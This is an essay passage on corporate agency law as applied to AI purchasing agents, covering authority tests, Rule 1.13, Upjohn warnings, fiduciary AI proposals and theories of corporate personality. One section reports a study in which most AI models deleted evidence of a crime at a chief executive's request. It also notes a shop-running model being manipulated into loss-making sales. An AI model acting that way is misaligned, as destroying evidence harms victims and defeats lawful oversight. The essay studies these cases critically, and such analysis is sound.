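The case, *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), reached the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries. Lord Hoffmann explained that courts should normally look to a company's constitution, company law and the ordinary rules of agency, but if those would defeat the purpose of a particular statute, a court must work out a special rule for it. Under the disclosure statute, a company knew about a holding when the person who had acquired it with the company's authority knew. Koo's knowledge therefore counted as Meridian's, and Meridian had broken the law.

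The New Zealand Court of Appeal had reached the same result by calling Koo the company's "directing mind and will." Judges had used that phrase since 1915, and Lord Denning later compared a company to a body with a brain that directs and hands that merely do the work. Robert Walker, a senior British judge, has doubts about such metaphors. In *Metaphor and Metaphysics in Company Law* (2015), he points out that outside very small companies, no single person is the directing mind for every purpose.

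Walker gives the example of a supermarket that sold an 18-rated video to a 14-year-old boy. The supermarket had a defense if it neither knew nor had reason to believe that the boy was under 18. The court held that the knowledge of the employee who made the sale, a young till attendant, counted as the company's. No other employee had to take orders from the attendant, so whether an employee's knowledge counts as the company's is a poor guide to whether that employee may instruct an agent.

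According to Oxford Law Blogs (2021), most judges and commentators have adopted Hoffmann's approach, but it is unpredictable, and appeals about attribution have not become less frequent. The uncertainty may grow as companies use more AI agents, because Hoffmann's rules attribute the acts and knowledge of natural persons to a company. They leave open whether Alder "knows" something that only its AI purchasing agent has recorded.

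### When an AI speaks for the company

When an AI agent makes an ordinary mistake in what it tells outsiders, the company may be liable, as Air Canada was for its chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). American agency law would probably lead to a similar result because the Restatement, as Powell notes, treats a program as its user's instrument. On this view, when Alder's purchasing agent accepts a supplier's offer, Alder itself has accepted it.

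Deals that no sensible company would make are harder cases. Desai and Riedl mention an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop, and people talked Claude into selling goods at a loss. The Restatement defines apparent authority as a power of an "agent or other actor," and it isn't obvious that a program qualifies as an actor. Even if it does, a customer who had tricked the program into an absurd price would struggle to show that they reasonably believed the company wanted the sale. Companies may choose to stand by such mistakes. Desai and Riedl describe a chief executive who honored the wrong prices his or her company's AI tools had quoted, which had much the same practical effect as ratification.

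### A test for instructions

An agent, human or artificial, can use these rules to test any instruction it receives in a company's name.

1. Who spoke? The agent should establish who sent the instruction and in what position. One human may be both a director and an officer, with different powers in each role.
2. Under what grant? The sender's authority should lead back, through everyone who delegated it, to the board, the bylaws or the certificate of incorporation. Implied authority counts, including authority that comes with a position or from a practice that the board has knowingly allowed.
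3. Within what limit? The grant may restrict the amount, the type of purchase or the period. Nobody can pass on more authority than they have.
4. Is the grant still in force? The agent should check for a revocation, and for any change that would make the company withdraw its consent.
5. Has anyone overridden the instruction? Only someone with authority over the sender can do so, and a board must do it by a valid vote or unanimous written consent.

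The agent should normally follow an instruction that passes if it is lawful, although an order that would seriously harm the company raises further questions. If two groups claim to be the board, the agent will need outside proof before it can complete the first step.

A company can build part of this test into its software. Desai and Riedl recommend using APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to one another, to keep AI agents within their authority. Alder's payment system could reject any order above $250,000 that lacked a second approval. That check would stop some unauthorized purchases but would miss a $100,000 order from someone with no authority to buy anything.

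### The $400,000 order

The finance chief approves a $400,000 steel order. The chief executive replies to the purchasing agent, "Agreed, go ahead." One director then writes that Alder must not buy the steel.

The finance chief's approval fails at the third step because the order is $150,000 over the limit. Splitting it into two orders of $200,000 would not help, because a reasonable agent would understand that the board meant to limit the size of a purchase and that the two orders are still one purchase.

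The order therefore depends on the chief executive's authority, since the chief executive's reply was an instruction and not just an opinion. The agent should look for the chief executive's powers in the bylaws and the board's resolutions. If these put the chief executive in charge of operations without a spending limit, they almost certainly cover a toolmaker's order for steel. But if the board has reserved all purchases above $250,000 for itself, the chief executive can't approve the order either, and the two officers have no more power together than they have separately. If the documents don't address the question, the authority may come from past practice. A chief executive who has approved orders of this size for years, with the board's knowledge and without objection, probably has implied authority to approve this one.

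The director's message does not override a valid order, but the agent should still check whether the board has made this director a committee of one with power over purchasing. It should also read the message for facts that bear on the officers' authority, since an objection alone is no reason to think that authority has changed. If the director had written that the board voted yesterday to freeze spending, the agent would have such a reason, and it should check the minutes before ordering anything.

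If the chief executive has authority, the agent should place the order and tell the director it has done so. If the price will hold for a few days, the agent could suggest to the chief executive that the board discuss the purchase first.

If the chief executive lacks authority, the agent should not order the steel until the board approves. The objecting director can block an approval sought by email, because written consent must be unanimous, but the other two directors can outvote the objector at a meeting. If the agent orders the steel before the board approves, a supplier who did not know about the limits might still be able to make Alder pay.

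## How a company's lawyer serves the company and not its managers

Someone with full authority can still give an order that harms the company. Company lawyers have long had to deal with such orders. They take instructions from managers every day, but their client is the company, and their profession has detailed rules for cases where the managers' interests conflict with the company's.

### Rule 1.13

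The main American text is *Rule 1.13* (2023) from the American Bar Association (ABA), a national body for lawyers. The ABA drafts model rules of conduct, which bind lawyers only where a state adopts them. Nebraska has adopted this rule, and the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-501.13. Organization as client* includes comments on how to apply it.

Paragraph (a) says that an organization's lawyer "represents the organization acting through its duly authorized constituents." Alder's lawyer therefore represents Alder, even if the chief executive hired the lawyer and the finance chief calls every week. What those officers tell the lawyer on company business is confidential, but this doesn't make them clients. The lawyer may not share Alder's confidential information with them unless Alder has authorized it, expressly or by implication.

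The lawyer must ordinarily accept the decisions of authorized constituents "even if their utility or prudence is doubtful," in the words of Nebraska's comments. This includes decisions that carry serious risk. If the finance chief asks for a contract to buy $180,000 of tool steel, a lawyer who thinks hand tools have no future can say so but should still draft the contract.

Paragraph (b) applies when the lawyer knows that someone in the organization is engaging in misconduct, or intends to, in a matter related to the lawyer's work. The conduct must either violate a legal duty to the organization or break a law in a way that could reasonably count as the organization's own violation. It must also be likely to cause the organization substantial injury. A finance chief who had Alder buy overpriced steel from a supplier the chief secretly owned would be violating a duty to Alder. If the chief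 lied on Alder's customs forms, that could count as Alder's own violation. A lawyer "cannot ignore the obvious," and circumstances can be enough to establish that the lawyer knew, even without a confession.

In such a case the lawyer must do what is reasonably necessary in the organization's best interest. That usually means "reporting up," or taking the matter to someone above the wrongdoer and, if it is serious enough, to the organization's highest authority, ordinarily the board. But if the finance chief has misunderstood a customs rule and corrects the form once the lawyer explains it, the lawyer may not need to tell anyone else. If the finance chief persists, the lawyer has to go higher. In a grave or urgent case, the lawyer may need to do so without speaking to the finance chief first.

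"Reporting out," or telling someone outside the organization, is much more restricted. Paragraph (c) permits but does not require it when the highest authority insists on a clear violation of law or fails to deal with one in time. The lawyer must also reasonably believe that the violation is reasonably certain to injure the organization substantially, and may reveal only what is necessary to prevent that injury. Lawyers hired by the company to investigate a suspected violation, or to defend against a claim about one, can't use this exception, because otherwise a company might be afraid to investigate itself. Some places allow even less disclosure. The D.C. Bar notes that the District of Columbia's version of the rule does not adopt the wider permission to disclose.

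A manager can't stop a report by firing the lawyer. Under paragraph (e), a lawyer who reasonably believes they were fired for reporting must make sure the company's highest authority knows about the firing.

### Upjohn and the warning to employees

In January 1976, accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of the drug company Upjohn had made payments to foreign officials to get government business. Upjohn's general counsel, Gerard Thomas, led an investigation. Lawyers sent a questionnaire to all the company's foreign general and area managers, and interviewed them and about 33 other officers and employees. Upjohn then reported certain payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. The federal tax agency demanded the questionnaires and interview notes, and Upjohn refused, citing attorney-client privilege.

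A federal appeals court held that the privilege covered only a "control group," the people senior enough to direct the company's response to legal advice. It reasoned that other employees' statements were not the client's, and it worried that a broader privilege would encourage top managers to ignore unpleasant facts.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). An individual client both knows the facts and acts on the advice, but in a company different people often do each. Junior employees can get a company into serious legal trouble, so its lawyers need to hear from them, and the advice must also reach the employees who will carry it out. The Court declined to set a general rule for future cases, but it held that the privilege protected what Upjohn's employees had told its lawyers.

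Many more people can therefore communicate with a company's lawyer on its behalf than can give the lawyer orders. A warehouse worker with no authority to buy steel for Alder can still supply information on Alder's behalf when its lawyer asks what happened to a shipment.

Such a conversation can be dangerous for the employee because the company controls the privilege. To seek more lenient treatment, a company under federal investigation may give prosecutors what its employees told its lawyers. That could include admissions by an employee who thought the lawyer represented them.

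Lawyers now give employees an "Upjohn warning" before such interviews, although the *Upjohn* decision does not address warnings. *Upjohn Warnings* (2009), by the ABA WCCC Working Group, suggests wording in which the lawyer explains that they represent only the corporation, and that the corporation alone can give up the privilege and can do so without notifying the employee. If the employee asks whether they need a lawyer, the company's lawyer can't advise them on that but should say they have the right to one. Many companies discipline or dismiss employees who refuse to cooperate.

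The company can also keep a conversation secret when the employee wants to reveal it. The U.S. government sued Wells Fargo and one of its vice presidents, Kurt Lofrano, for fraud. Lofrano wanted to defend himself by showing that he had relied on advice from the bank's lawyers, but the bank objected. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that he could not use the advice without the bank's consent. *Navigating Conflicting Roles* argues that lawyers should therefore also warn employees in some everyday consultations, whenever the employee's interests might conflict with the company's.

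Too little warning can hurt the company as well. If an employee reasonably believes that the company's lawyer is also theirs, they may become an "accidental client" with their own attorney-client privilege, and the lawyer may have to stop representing both. But a warning before every conversation might make employees say less, which would defeat the purpose of the privilege.

A warning can also impose too much secrecy. In 2015 the engineering contractor KBR agreed to pay a $130,000 penalty, without admitting wrongdoing, after the SEC objected to a form it used in internal investigations. Under the form, employees could be disciplined if they discussed an interview or its subject with outsiders without first asking the company's lawyers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Keep This Between Us—and the Government*, the SEC was concerned that this could discourage whistleblowing.

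### Advice that puts managers at risk

A company and its employees may have different interests, which is fairly obvious in an internal investigation but less so when a manager asks for legal advice about the company's plans. The ABA's ethics committee addressed the second situation in Formal Opinion 514, published in January 2025. The opinion covers advice about an organization's future actions when the managers who receive the advice could face personal liability for acting on it (Bar Association of San Francisco, 2025).

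Suppose Alder wants to sell tools to the government, and its chief executive would have to sign a certificate that all the steel in them is American. The lawyer thinks the certificate is probably accurate but isn't sure. Alder might sensibly take the risk, because it could afford a fine. But a personal lawsuit could ruin the chief executive, who is also the person receiving the lawyer's advice on Alder's behalf.

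The committee first considered whether the lawyer must tell the organization about the legal risk to its managers. It concluded that the lawyer sometimes must, depending on the facts, because the organization may need to know about the risk to make a good decision. For example, Alder might decide to check its suppliers' records before asking anyone to sign.

The second question was what the lawyer owes the managers. They aren't clients, but the lawyer can't leave them with a false impression. Stevens, in *Duties to Organizational Clients and Constituents*, quotes the opinion's list of points the lawyer may need to discuss, including that managers could face personal risk if they act for the organization in the matter, and that they must get advice about their own position from their own lawyer. According to the ABA Journal's *What are ethical obligations for an organization's counsel when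 giving legal advice*, the committee recommends explaining the lawyer's role "early and often," not only when a manager is about to rely on a misunderstanding.

So Alder's lawyer can tell the chief executive that whoever signs the certificate may be personally liable. The chief executive needs a separate lawyer for advice on whether to sign, given their own savings and family.

### When the board is the wrongdoer

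Reporting up works only if someone higher up is willing to act. Suppose all three of Alder's directors secretly own shares in the supplier that overcharges the company for steel. The lawyer can report the overcharging to the board, but the directors already know about it and profit from it.

According to Nebraska's comments, the law may sometimes place the highest authority elsewhere, such as with a company's independent directors, but Alder has none in this case. The lawyer could then consider reporting the scheme outside the company if it is clearly illegal and reasonably certain to injure Alder substantially. Rule 1.13 does not specify whom to tell. The shareholders might be a better choice than a regulator because they can elect new directors and sue the present ones to make them perform their duties. If the directors are using the lawyer's work to further a crime or fraud, the lawyer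 may have to withdraw.

Shareholders may also sue in Alder's name while the directors run the company. According to Nebraska's comments, having the organization as the client "does not alone resolve the issue" of whether its lawyer may defend such a case. Most of these suits are routine, and the company's lawyer can defend them. But when a suit involves serious accusations against the people in control, the lawyer's duty to the company may conflict with the lawyer's relationship with the board.

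The rule still identifies Alder as the client, but the lawyer has lost every trustworthy source of instructions from Alder and has to rely much more on their own judgment of what would be good for the company.

That judgment concerns the company's good and not the public's. If the directors decided to dump Alder's waste oil in a river, paragraph (c) would let the lawyer disclose this only to prevent substantial injury to Alder, such as heavy fines. A lawyer who wanted to disclose it to protect the people downstream would have to rely on other confidentiality rules, which may allow it.

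### What counts as the company's interest

Rule 1.13 repeatedly refers to "the best interest of the organization" without defining it. Corporate law gives more guidance, but that guidance depends on where the company is incorporated and what kind of company it is.

Delaware law generally puts shareholders first. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled the classified-advertising company craigslist, and eBay owned a minority of its shares. Craigslist offered most of its services free, and the two men wanted to keep it that way. They adopted a "poison pill," which would have made it ruinously expensive for eBay to buy more shares, and said it protected craigslist's culture of public service. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck the plan down, holding that the directors of a for-profit corporation could not justify it by a policy of deliberately not maximizing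 the company's economic value for its stockholders.

The decision leaves directors more freedom than it may seem to, because American courts rarely second-guess a board that acts in good faith and can point to some long-term benefit for shareholders. Alder's board could give steel to a local trade school on the theory that the school's graduates will buy Alder's tools. The board would have a weaker legal defense if it announced that it no longer cared whether Alder made money.

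British law also starts with shareholders but requires directors to consider more than their interests. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 tells a director to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members as a whole. In doing so, they must have regard to matters such as the long-term consequences of their decisions, employees' interests, relations with suppliers and customers, and the effect on the community and environment.

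Delaware offers another option, the public benefit corporation. Such a company names one or more public benefits in its certificate of incorporation. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against those benefits and the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct. The statute does not specify how much weight to give each.

Suppose Alder could make more money by closing its hand-tool workshop. As an ordinary Delaware corporation, Alder has a straightforward reason to do so. A British board would have to consider the workers, but could still close the workshop if it believed in good faith that this would best promote the company's success for its members. If Alder were a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose was to train apprentices, and the workshop trained most of them, its board might be justified in keeping the workshop open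 at some cost to the stockholders.

For anyone who serves the company, these differences matter less often than one might expect, because deciding what is good for the company is usually the board's job. Alder's lawyer can draft a steel contract without a theory of corporate purpose, and needs one mainly when the people who would normally decide have become unreliable.

### What an AI agent could copy

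Alder's purchasing agent could follow much of the lawyer's example. It could treat Alder as its principal, carry out authorized orders that it considers unwise, and refer suspected fraud to someone above the suspect. It could also give a version of an Upjohn warning by reminding employees that it works for Alder and that Alder can read whatever they tell it. But it could report the finance chief to the board only if Alder gave it a way to reach the board that the finance chief couldn't block.

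Without such arrangements, an AI agent may treat the most senior manager it hears from as the company itself. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested this with 16 AI models in a scenario about a fictional bank that traded cryptocurrency. Each model was assigned to monitor employees' messages and could delete them. One employee wrote that they had found evidence of fraud and would confront the chief executive, then tell the federal authorities. Later the employee messaged a colleague while stuck and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then told the model that the employee had been permanently "taken care of" and asked it to delete the employee's messages from that day.

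Twelve of the 16 models deleted evidence in at least one of their ten runs, and they did so in 105 of the 160 runs overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in every run. The prompt told the models to obey the chief executive and protect the firm's profits, so the results partly reflect bad instructions, and developers have since released newer models. But real companies may also write bad instructions. A company lawyer who received the same request would know that a chief executive has no authority to have the company destroy evidence of a crime.

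Reporting outside the company would be harder for an AI system to copy safely. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI system reporting wrongdoing by the organization that made or deployed it should start with that organization's internal compliance office. The system could go to an independent auditor or a regulator if the case was urgent or the internal report failed. Someone would also have to check that the system had legitimate access to its information, that its claim was coherent, and that reliable evidence did not contradict it. The proposal treats whistleblowing as a way to protect the public, whereas the exception in Rule 1.13 lets a lawyer report outside the company to protect the client.

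Slavkovik and colleagues recognize that false reports and deliberate manipulation are serious risks. A competitor could send Alder's purchasing agent forged invoices to trick it into reporting Alder to the authorities. A human lawyer can be fooled too, but can visit the warehouse, question the finance chief in person and consult a colleague before doing anything drastic. Alder would be prudent to let its agent report up, and to let the humans who receive those reports decide whether to report out.

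The lawyer's model also relies on the threat of disciplinary proceedings or a malpractice suit against a lawyer who fails to give a proper warning. Software has no law license that could be taken away. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers substitutes, such as disabling an AI agent that breaks the law, confiscating its assets or banning it from certain activities, but finds that they would be difficult to design. It also discusses an alternative based on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that people can regard law as a source of obligations and not just of threats. An AI agent designed to take that attitude would, at least in theory, comply even when nobody could punish it.

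Rule 1.13 also depends on professional judgment. The lawyer has to decide what they "reasonably believe," how much injury is "substantial," and whether a manager has made an innocent mistake. A capable AI agent may be able to make these judgments, but a human at Alder should be responsible for reviewing them.

### Proposals for loyal AI

Several legal scholars and computer scientists want to build AI systems around the duties of a fiduciary, someone who must act for another's benefit. Lawyers and company directors are fiduciaries. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) recommends fiduciary duty as a standard for AI because nobody can write instructions that cover every situation, and the law has long used these duties to fill the gaps in human agents' instructions.

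The duty of loyalty needs some adjustment for software. Kolt explains that the duty exists because agents may exploit their position for their own benefit, but reports that legal scholars have emphatically rejected the idea that AI agents act in self-interest. An AI agent can still serve the wrong interests because other parties shape what it does.

Riedl and Desai propose training AI agents to be loyal to their principal except where that would break the law. In a variation on their shopping example, the agent passes over the cheapest phonograph because another seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, a cause the agent was trained to favor. They regard this as disloyal, since the buyer never asked to pay for the agent's values. By the same reasoning, Alder's purchasing agent should not pay extra for low-carbon steel unless Alder wants it to. In their other article, Desai and Riedl advise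 against applying agency law directly to AI agents, and instead use it to specify the harms designers should avoid and the goals they should meet.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places fiduciary duties on the developer, not the AI system. The developer controls how an assistant behaves and what it remembers, while users come to rely on the assistant and can't check whether it is working in their interests. Lange argues that a developer who designs an assistant to invite this reliance owes its users loyalty, care, good faith and candor. A developer could breach these duties without harming anyone, for example by tuning an assistant to keep people using it when that conflicts with their interests. This approach avoids the problem of punishing software, because a developer is a person or company that a court can hold liable.

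These proposals are mostly about people who use AI systems for themselves. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), for instance, describes the duty of loyalty as requiring AI systems to act strictly in the best interests of their users while avoiding wrongdoing. At Alder, the finance chief is a user. An agent loyal to the finance chief might keep quiet about the overpriced steel from the finance chief's own supplier, and Alder would keep paying for it.

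*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) offers a procedure that fits companies better. The designer studies the context in which the system will work and identifies its principals before assessing their best interests and making the system loyal and careful in serving them. At the identification step, Alder's designer could name the company as the principal and list the finance chief among the people who may give orders on its behalf.

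## Whether a corporation has a will of its own

A designer who names Alder as an AI agent's principal treats the company as distinct from the finance chief, the directors and everyone else connected with it. The law does the same. But legal theorists and philosophers disagree about whether a company can want or believe anything in its own right, or whether "Alder wants steel" is only shorthand for what certain people have decided.

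### Theories of the corporation

One old view is that a corporation is a fiction. John Dewey's *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926) traces this theory to Pope Innocent IV, who reigned from 1243 to 1254. Innocent reasoned that the Church could not excommunicate a cathedral chapter, the group of clergy attached to a cathedral, because a chapter was only a name, with neither a body nor a will. The Church could still excommunicate each member of the chapter.

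The concession theory holds that a corporation has only the powers the state has granted it. Dewey connects it with the rise of nation states, whose governments regarded guilds, communes and religious congregations as rivals. Writers often treat the fiction and concession theories as one, as Banaś (2025) does in *Ontology of Legal Personhood*, but a person can hold either without the other. Someone who accepts the concession theory can believe both that Alder is real and that its legal powers come from Delaware.

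On the aggregate theory, a corporation is just a group of individuals and the arrangements among them. Jensen and Meckling, the economists who defined agency as a kind of contract, wrote that "the firm is not an individual." *Real Entity Theory Without Metaphysics* (Micheler and Chim, 2025) discusses the work of the legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge, who warns that people who treat a corporation as a real thing can forget that "corporations do not do things, people do." On this view, a claim about what Alder wants must be a claim about what some of its people want or have agreed to do.

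The German jurist Otto von Gierke held that a corporation is a real person that the law recognizes but does not create. The English legal historian Frederic William Maitland, who translated Gierke, summarized this view by calling a corporate body "a living organism and a real person" with a will of its own. Maitland leaned toward this theory, though Dewey thought he was much more interested in comparing German and English law than in any theory.

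A modern version drops the comparison to organisms. Micheler and Chim argue that people who work together develop shared routines, procedures and culture, which newcomers learn and teach to others. This structure can outlast everyone who created it, and it changes what people do. Micheler and Chim cite an experiment by Lynne Zucker in which people acted differently when they saw themselves as part of an organization. They also cite Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which found that NASA's staff had come to treat signs of danger as normal, so nobody could attribute the disaster to any single person.

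This evidence makes it hard to explain what a company does by looking at its people one at a time, but it doesn't show that a company has a will. A traffic jam can continue after all its original cars have left, and it affects how each driver behaves, but it doesn't want anything.

Susan Watson, another legal scholar, objects that a company becomes a legal person by completing a registration process, not because a group already exists. A shelf company, which somebody registers and leaves unused until a buyer needs one, is as much a legal person as Alder. Micheler and Chim accept this. Their theory is about the organization, and they treat the company as a legal vehicle that an organization may use.

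Hardman (2023), in *Fixing the misalignment of the concession of corporate legal personality*, combines the two ideas by treating legal personality as a concession from the state to something real, the firm. But somebody can legally register a company before any firm exists, and one firm can use many companies. Suppose Alder's owners put its warehouse, patents and workshop into three companies, so that a lawsuit against one couldn't reach the others' property. The staff might carry on exactly as before, but a purchasing agent serving "the organization" would still need to know which company was buying the steel, and it could learn this only from the legal arrangements.

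### How much the choice of theory matters

Dewey thought that lawyers didn't need any of these theories, because in law "person" means whatever the law makes it mean. Maitland had described a corporation as a "right-and-duty-bearing unit," and Dewey suggested using "person" simply as a synonym for that phrase. A corporation can then count as a person without resembling a human being, just as a wine can count as dry without having the properties of dry solids.

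People had also used each theory for opposite purposes. Some ascribed real personality to trade unions to make them easier to sue, while others ascribed it to groups to strengthen them against outside control. The fiction theory seemed to limit corporations, but it could also give them considerable freedom, since a corporation with no soul can't be guilty of a wrong. Knowing that a judge accepts the fiction theory therefore helps little in predicting how the judge will rule.

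Dewey thought the law could usefully treat only some things as persons. Having rights and duties would not change how trees or molecules behave, but it does change how human beings and organized groups behave. For example, Alder's staff inspect its tools partly because injured customers can sue the company. Dewey thought the facts determine which things respond to rights and duties in this way, but that calling them all "persons" is a choice of words.

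H. L. A. Hart was also impatient with the traditional theories. Banaś explains that in a 1953 lecture, Hart argued that they all came from asking what the word "corporation" stands for. He preferred to ask under what conditions whole sentences containing such a word are true. Dunlop, in *Developments in English Jurisprudence*, quotes Hart's example of a trick in a card game. One explains what a trick is by describing the rules and the play that make it true that somebody has "taken a trick," and by showing how players use those words to draw a conclusion from the rules.

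The method works for many statements about Alder. "Alder owes the supplier $180,000" is true if someone with authority bought this steel on Alder's behalf and the law makes a company liable for such purchases. Anyone who knows those facts and rules can understand the debt without deciding whether Alder is a fiction or an organism.

Legal rules are less helpful for a statement like "Alder thinks hand tools have no future." If the board has passed a resolution saying so, the rules on board decisions make the statement true. Otherwise, no legal rule specifies when a company has an opinion about the tool market, and an agent that needs to know has to infer it from budgets, plans and what various managers have said. Those managers may disagree, and even if each one's opinions are consistent, they may not combine into a consistent opinion that could be attributed to Alder.

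### The discursive dilemma

This difficulty is central to Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011), which argues that some groups are agents. A group agent is organized so that it forms and acts on judgments of its own.

To be an agent in Pettit's sense, something only has to represent its surroundings, have a goal, and act on its representations to achieve that goal. *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* gives the example of an imaginary robot, six inches high, that rolls around a table and sets fallen bottles upright. It ignores photographs of bottles, and it leaves a bottle alone if lifting it would knock it off the table. A group can also be an agent, but only if its judgments are consistent enough to act on.

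Suppose Alder's board is considering a $400,000 steel purchase that only the board can approve. The directors, Ames, Boyd and Cole, agree that Alder should buy if and only if the supplier is sound and the price is fair. They hold the following views.

| | Is the supplier sound? | Is the price fair? | Should Alder buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boyd | Yes | No | No |
| Cole | No | Yes | No |
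| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A board's majority views can contradict each other even when each director's views are consistent. For example, most directors might think a supplier is sound, most might think its price is fair, and most might still oppose the purchase, even though those two judgments together require it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

Under premise-based voting, the board votes on the supplier and the price, and the results determine whether Alder buys the steel. Alder buys it, although Boyd and Cole both think it shouldn't. Under conclusion-based voting, the directors vote only on the purchase, and Alder doesn't buy. The board then can't give a reason that most of its members accept, so the staff won't know whether to look for another supplier or a lower price.

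Pettit notes in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that people who want groups to decide by debating reasons could favor either procedure. The directors can debate the supplier and the price and then vote on the purchase, or they can vote on the supplier and the price directly.

Changing the number of votes needed doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every director's vote counts equally and the board treats every proposition alike, so only the number of supporters matters. If two supporters are enough, the board holds that the supplier is sound, that the price is fair and that Alder should not buy. If one supporter defeats two, the board finds the supplier unsound and the price unfair, but buys the steel. If the board requires unanimity, it has no view on any of the three questions. To reach a complete and consistent set of judgments, the board must give some directors more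 weight or treat some propositions differently, as it does when it lets the votes on the premises settle the conclusion.

The dilemma can also occur in reverse. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* describes three judges who must order a retrial if the trial used inadmissible evidence or if the defendant's confession was forced. One judge accepts only the objection to the evidence, another accepts only the objection to the confession, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three therefore favor a retrial, even though a majority rejects each ground for one.

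### What an AI agent can infer from the votes

Suppose the purchasing agent has only part of the board's minutes, which shows that the directors voted 2–1 that the supplier is sound and 2–1 that the price is fair. The agent can't conclude from these totals that the board wants the steel, because as few as one of the three directors may have voted yes on both questions.

More generally, if *a* of a board's *n* directors accept one condition and *b* accept the other, at least *a* + *b* − *n* accept both. At Alder that minimum is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which is not a majority. If either vote had been unanimous, at least two directors would have accepted both conditions.

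If the names showed that Ames and Boyd had both voted yes each time, the agent could predict that a vote on the purchase would pass. But it would still need a decision from the board before spending $400,000. The votes on the supplier and the price count as that decision only if the board has resolved that they will settle the purchase. Otherwise, the agent should ask whether the board then voted on the purchase itself.

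### Whether the board has a mind of its own

List and Pettit argue from the dilemma that we have to treat groups like boards as agents in their own right to explain what they do. If two companies' directors hold exactly the same opinions, but one board votes on the premises and the other on the conclusion, one company will buy the steel and the other won't. Nobody could predict either decision from the directors' opinions without also knowing the procedure. A board can also notice that its judgments conflict and decide which one to give up, much as a person can.

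*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* disputes this argument based on what it describes as a first empirical test of it. It finds that the dilemma reveals no discontinuity between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, though it suggests that majority voting falls short of the rationality we expect from an individual. If so, the dilemma is useful to people who design boards and committees but doesn't establish that groups have minds.

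Directors can also vote tactically. Boyd thinks the supplier is sound but opposes the purchase because of the price. Under premise-based voting, honest votes would lead Alder to buy, so Boyd might vote against the motion that the supplier is sound. The motion would then fail, and so would the purchase. The minutes would record that the board does not consider the supplier sound, although two of its three members think it is. An agent that took this to be Alder's belief might recommend ending all business with the supplier. To avoid this mistake, the agent would have to consider what Boyd was trying to do rather than what Alder believes.

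These objections count against treating every result of a vote as the belief of a group mind. But a company's decision can still differ from what most of its directors would choose individually, and an agent that serves Alder should follow the company's decision.

### How one person speaks for many

Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) explains how someone can speak for a group without supposing that the group has a mind. Hobbes borrows the idea of an actor from the theater. An actor speaks or acts on behalf of someone else, the author, who owns the actor's words. The actor's agreements bind the author, but only as far as the author has authorized them. Anyone who deals with an actor without knowing the extent of that authority does so at their own risk, which is a harsher rule than the modern law of apparent authority.

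Hobbes argues that a crowd becomes one person when a single representative speaks for it with the consent of each member. It is one person because of "the Unity of the Representer, not the Unity of the Represented," so the members can disagree about everything except who represents them.

Large companies don't fit this description well, because their shareholders and employees seldom consent individually to whoever speaks for the company. Hobbes's remarks about inanimate things may fit better. A bridge can't authorize anyone to act for it, but its owners or governors can authorize an overseer to act in its name, as long as there is a state. Alder's finance chief may be in much the same position. The authority to buy steel comes from the board, which has its own powers under Delaware law, and nobody has to suppose that Alder itself wanted the finance chief to have it.

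Hobbes allows the representative to be an assembly, in which case the voice of the majority counts as the voice of all. Opposing votes cancel out, and any left over stand uncontradicted. On Alder's board, this leaves one vote for the supplier, one for the price and one against the purchase. Each stands uncontradicted on its own question, but the three results can't all be right under the test the board has agreed on. Hobbes's account identifies the board as Alder's representative, but the board also needs a procedure to determine what it is saying.

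### The spokesperson who says what nobody believes

A group's official position can be one that none of its members holds. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) describes three employees considering a pay sacrifice. A majority supports each criterion for making the sacrifice, but all three reject the sacrifice itself.

The same thing could happen at Alder if the board added a third condition, that the warehouse has room for the steel. Suppose Ames thinks there is no room, Boyd thinks the price is unfair, Cole thinks the supplier is unsound, and each thinks the other two conditions are met. Each condition passes 2–1, so under premise-based voting the board approves a purchase that every director thinks it should reject. Ames, who chairs the board, then writes to the supplier, "Alder is satisfied that this purchase meets its conditions."

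Nobody on the board, including Ames, believes that sentence. It is still Alder's statement, because the board followed its agreed procedure and authorized Ames to announce the result. If List and Pettit are right about group agents, Ames may be sincerely reporting Alder's judgment. Someone who denies that companies make judgments can say that Ames is reporting the result of a vote, as an election official might announce that a candidate they voted against has won. On either account, the supplier is entitled to treat the letter as Alder's statement.

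Now suppose the board never voted and Ames invented the approval. The statement would lack the board's authority even if all three directors happened to agree with it, though the supplier might still be able to hold Alder to the deal through Ames's apparent authority.

The purchasing agent therefore shouldn't poll the directors to find out what Alder has decided. If it asked each of them privately whether the purchase met the conditions, all three would say no, and it might wrongly conclude that the board had not approved the steel. But if the agent learns that every director is opposed, it should tell the board before placing the order. The directors may not have realized that their combined votes approved the purchase, and they can still change the decision.

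### What this means for the argument from the corporation

The argument from the corporation relies on the fact that people serve companies well enough without a theory of identity, and explains this by the law's stipulation of who the principal is. If group agents are real, the law is only part of the explanation. People can tell what Alder wants partly because its board turns conflicting opinions into decisions, its managers remember those decisions and apply them to new cases, and its routines survive changes of staff, none of which Delaware can bring about by registering the company.

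A shelf company has no will of its own. Its legal identity is as clear as Alder's, and a lawyer could easily file its annual report, but a purchasing agent assigned to it would have nothing to buy until a human decided what the company was for.

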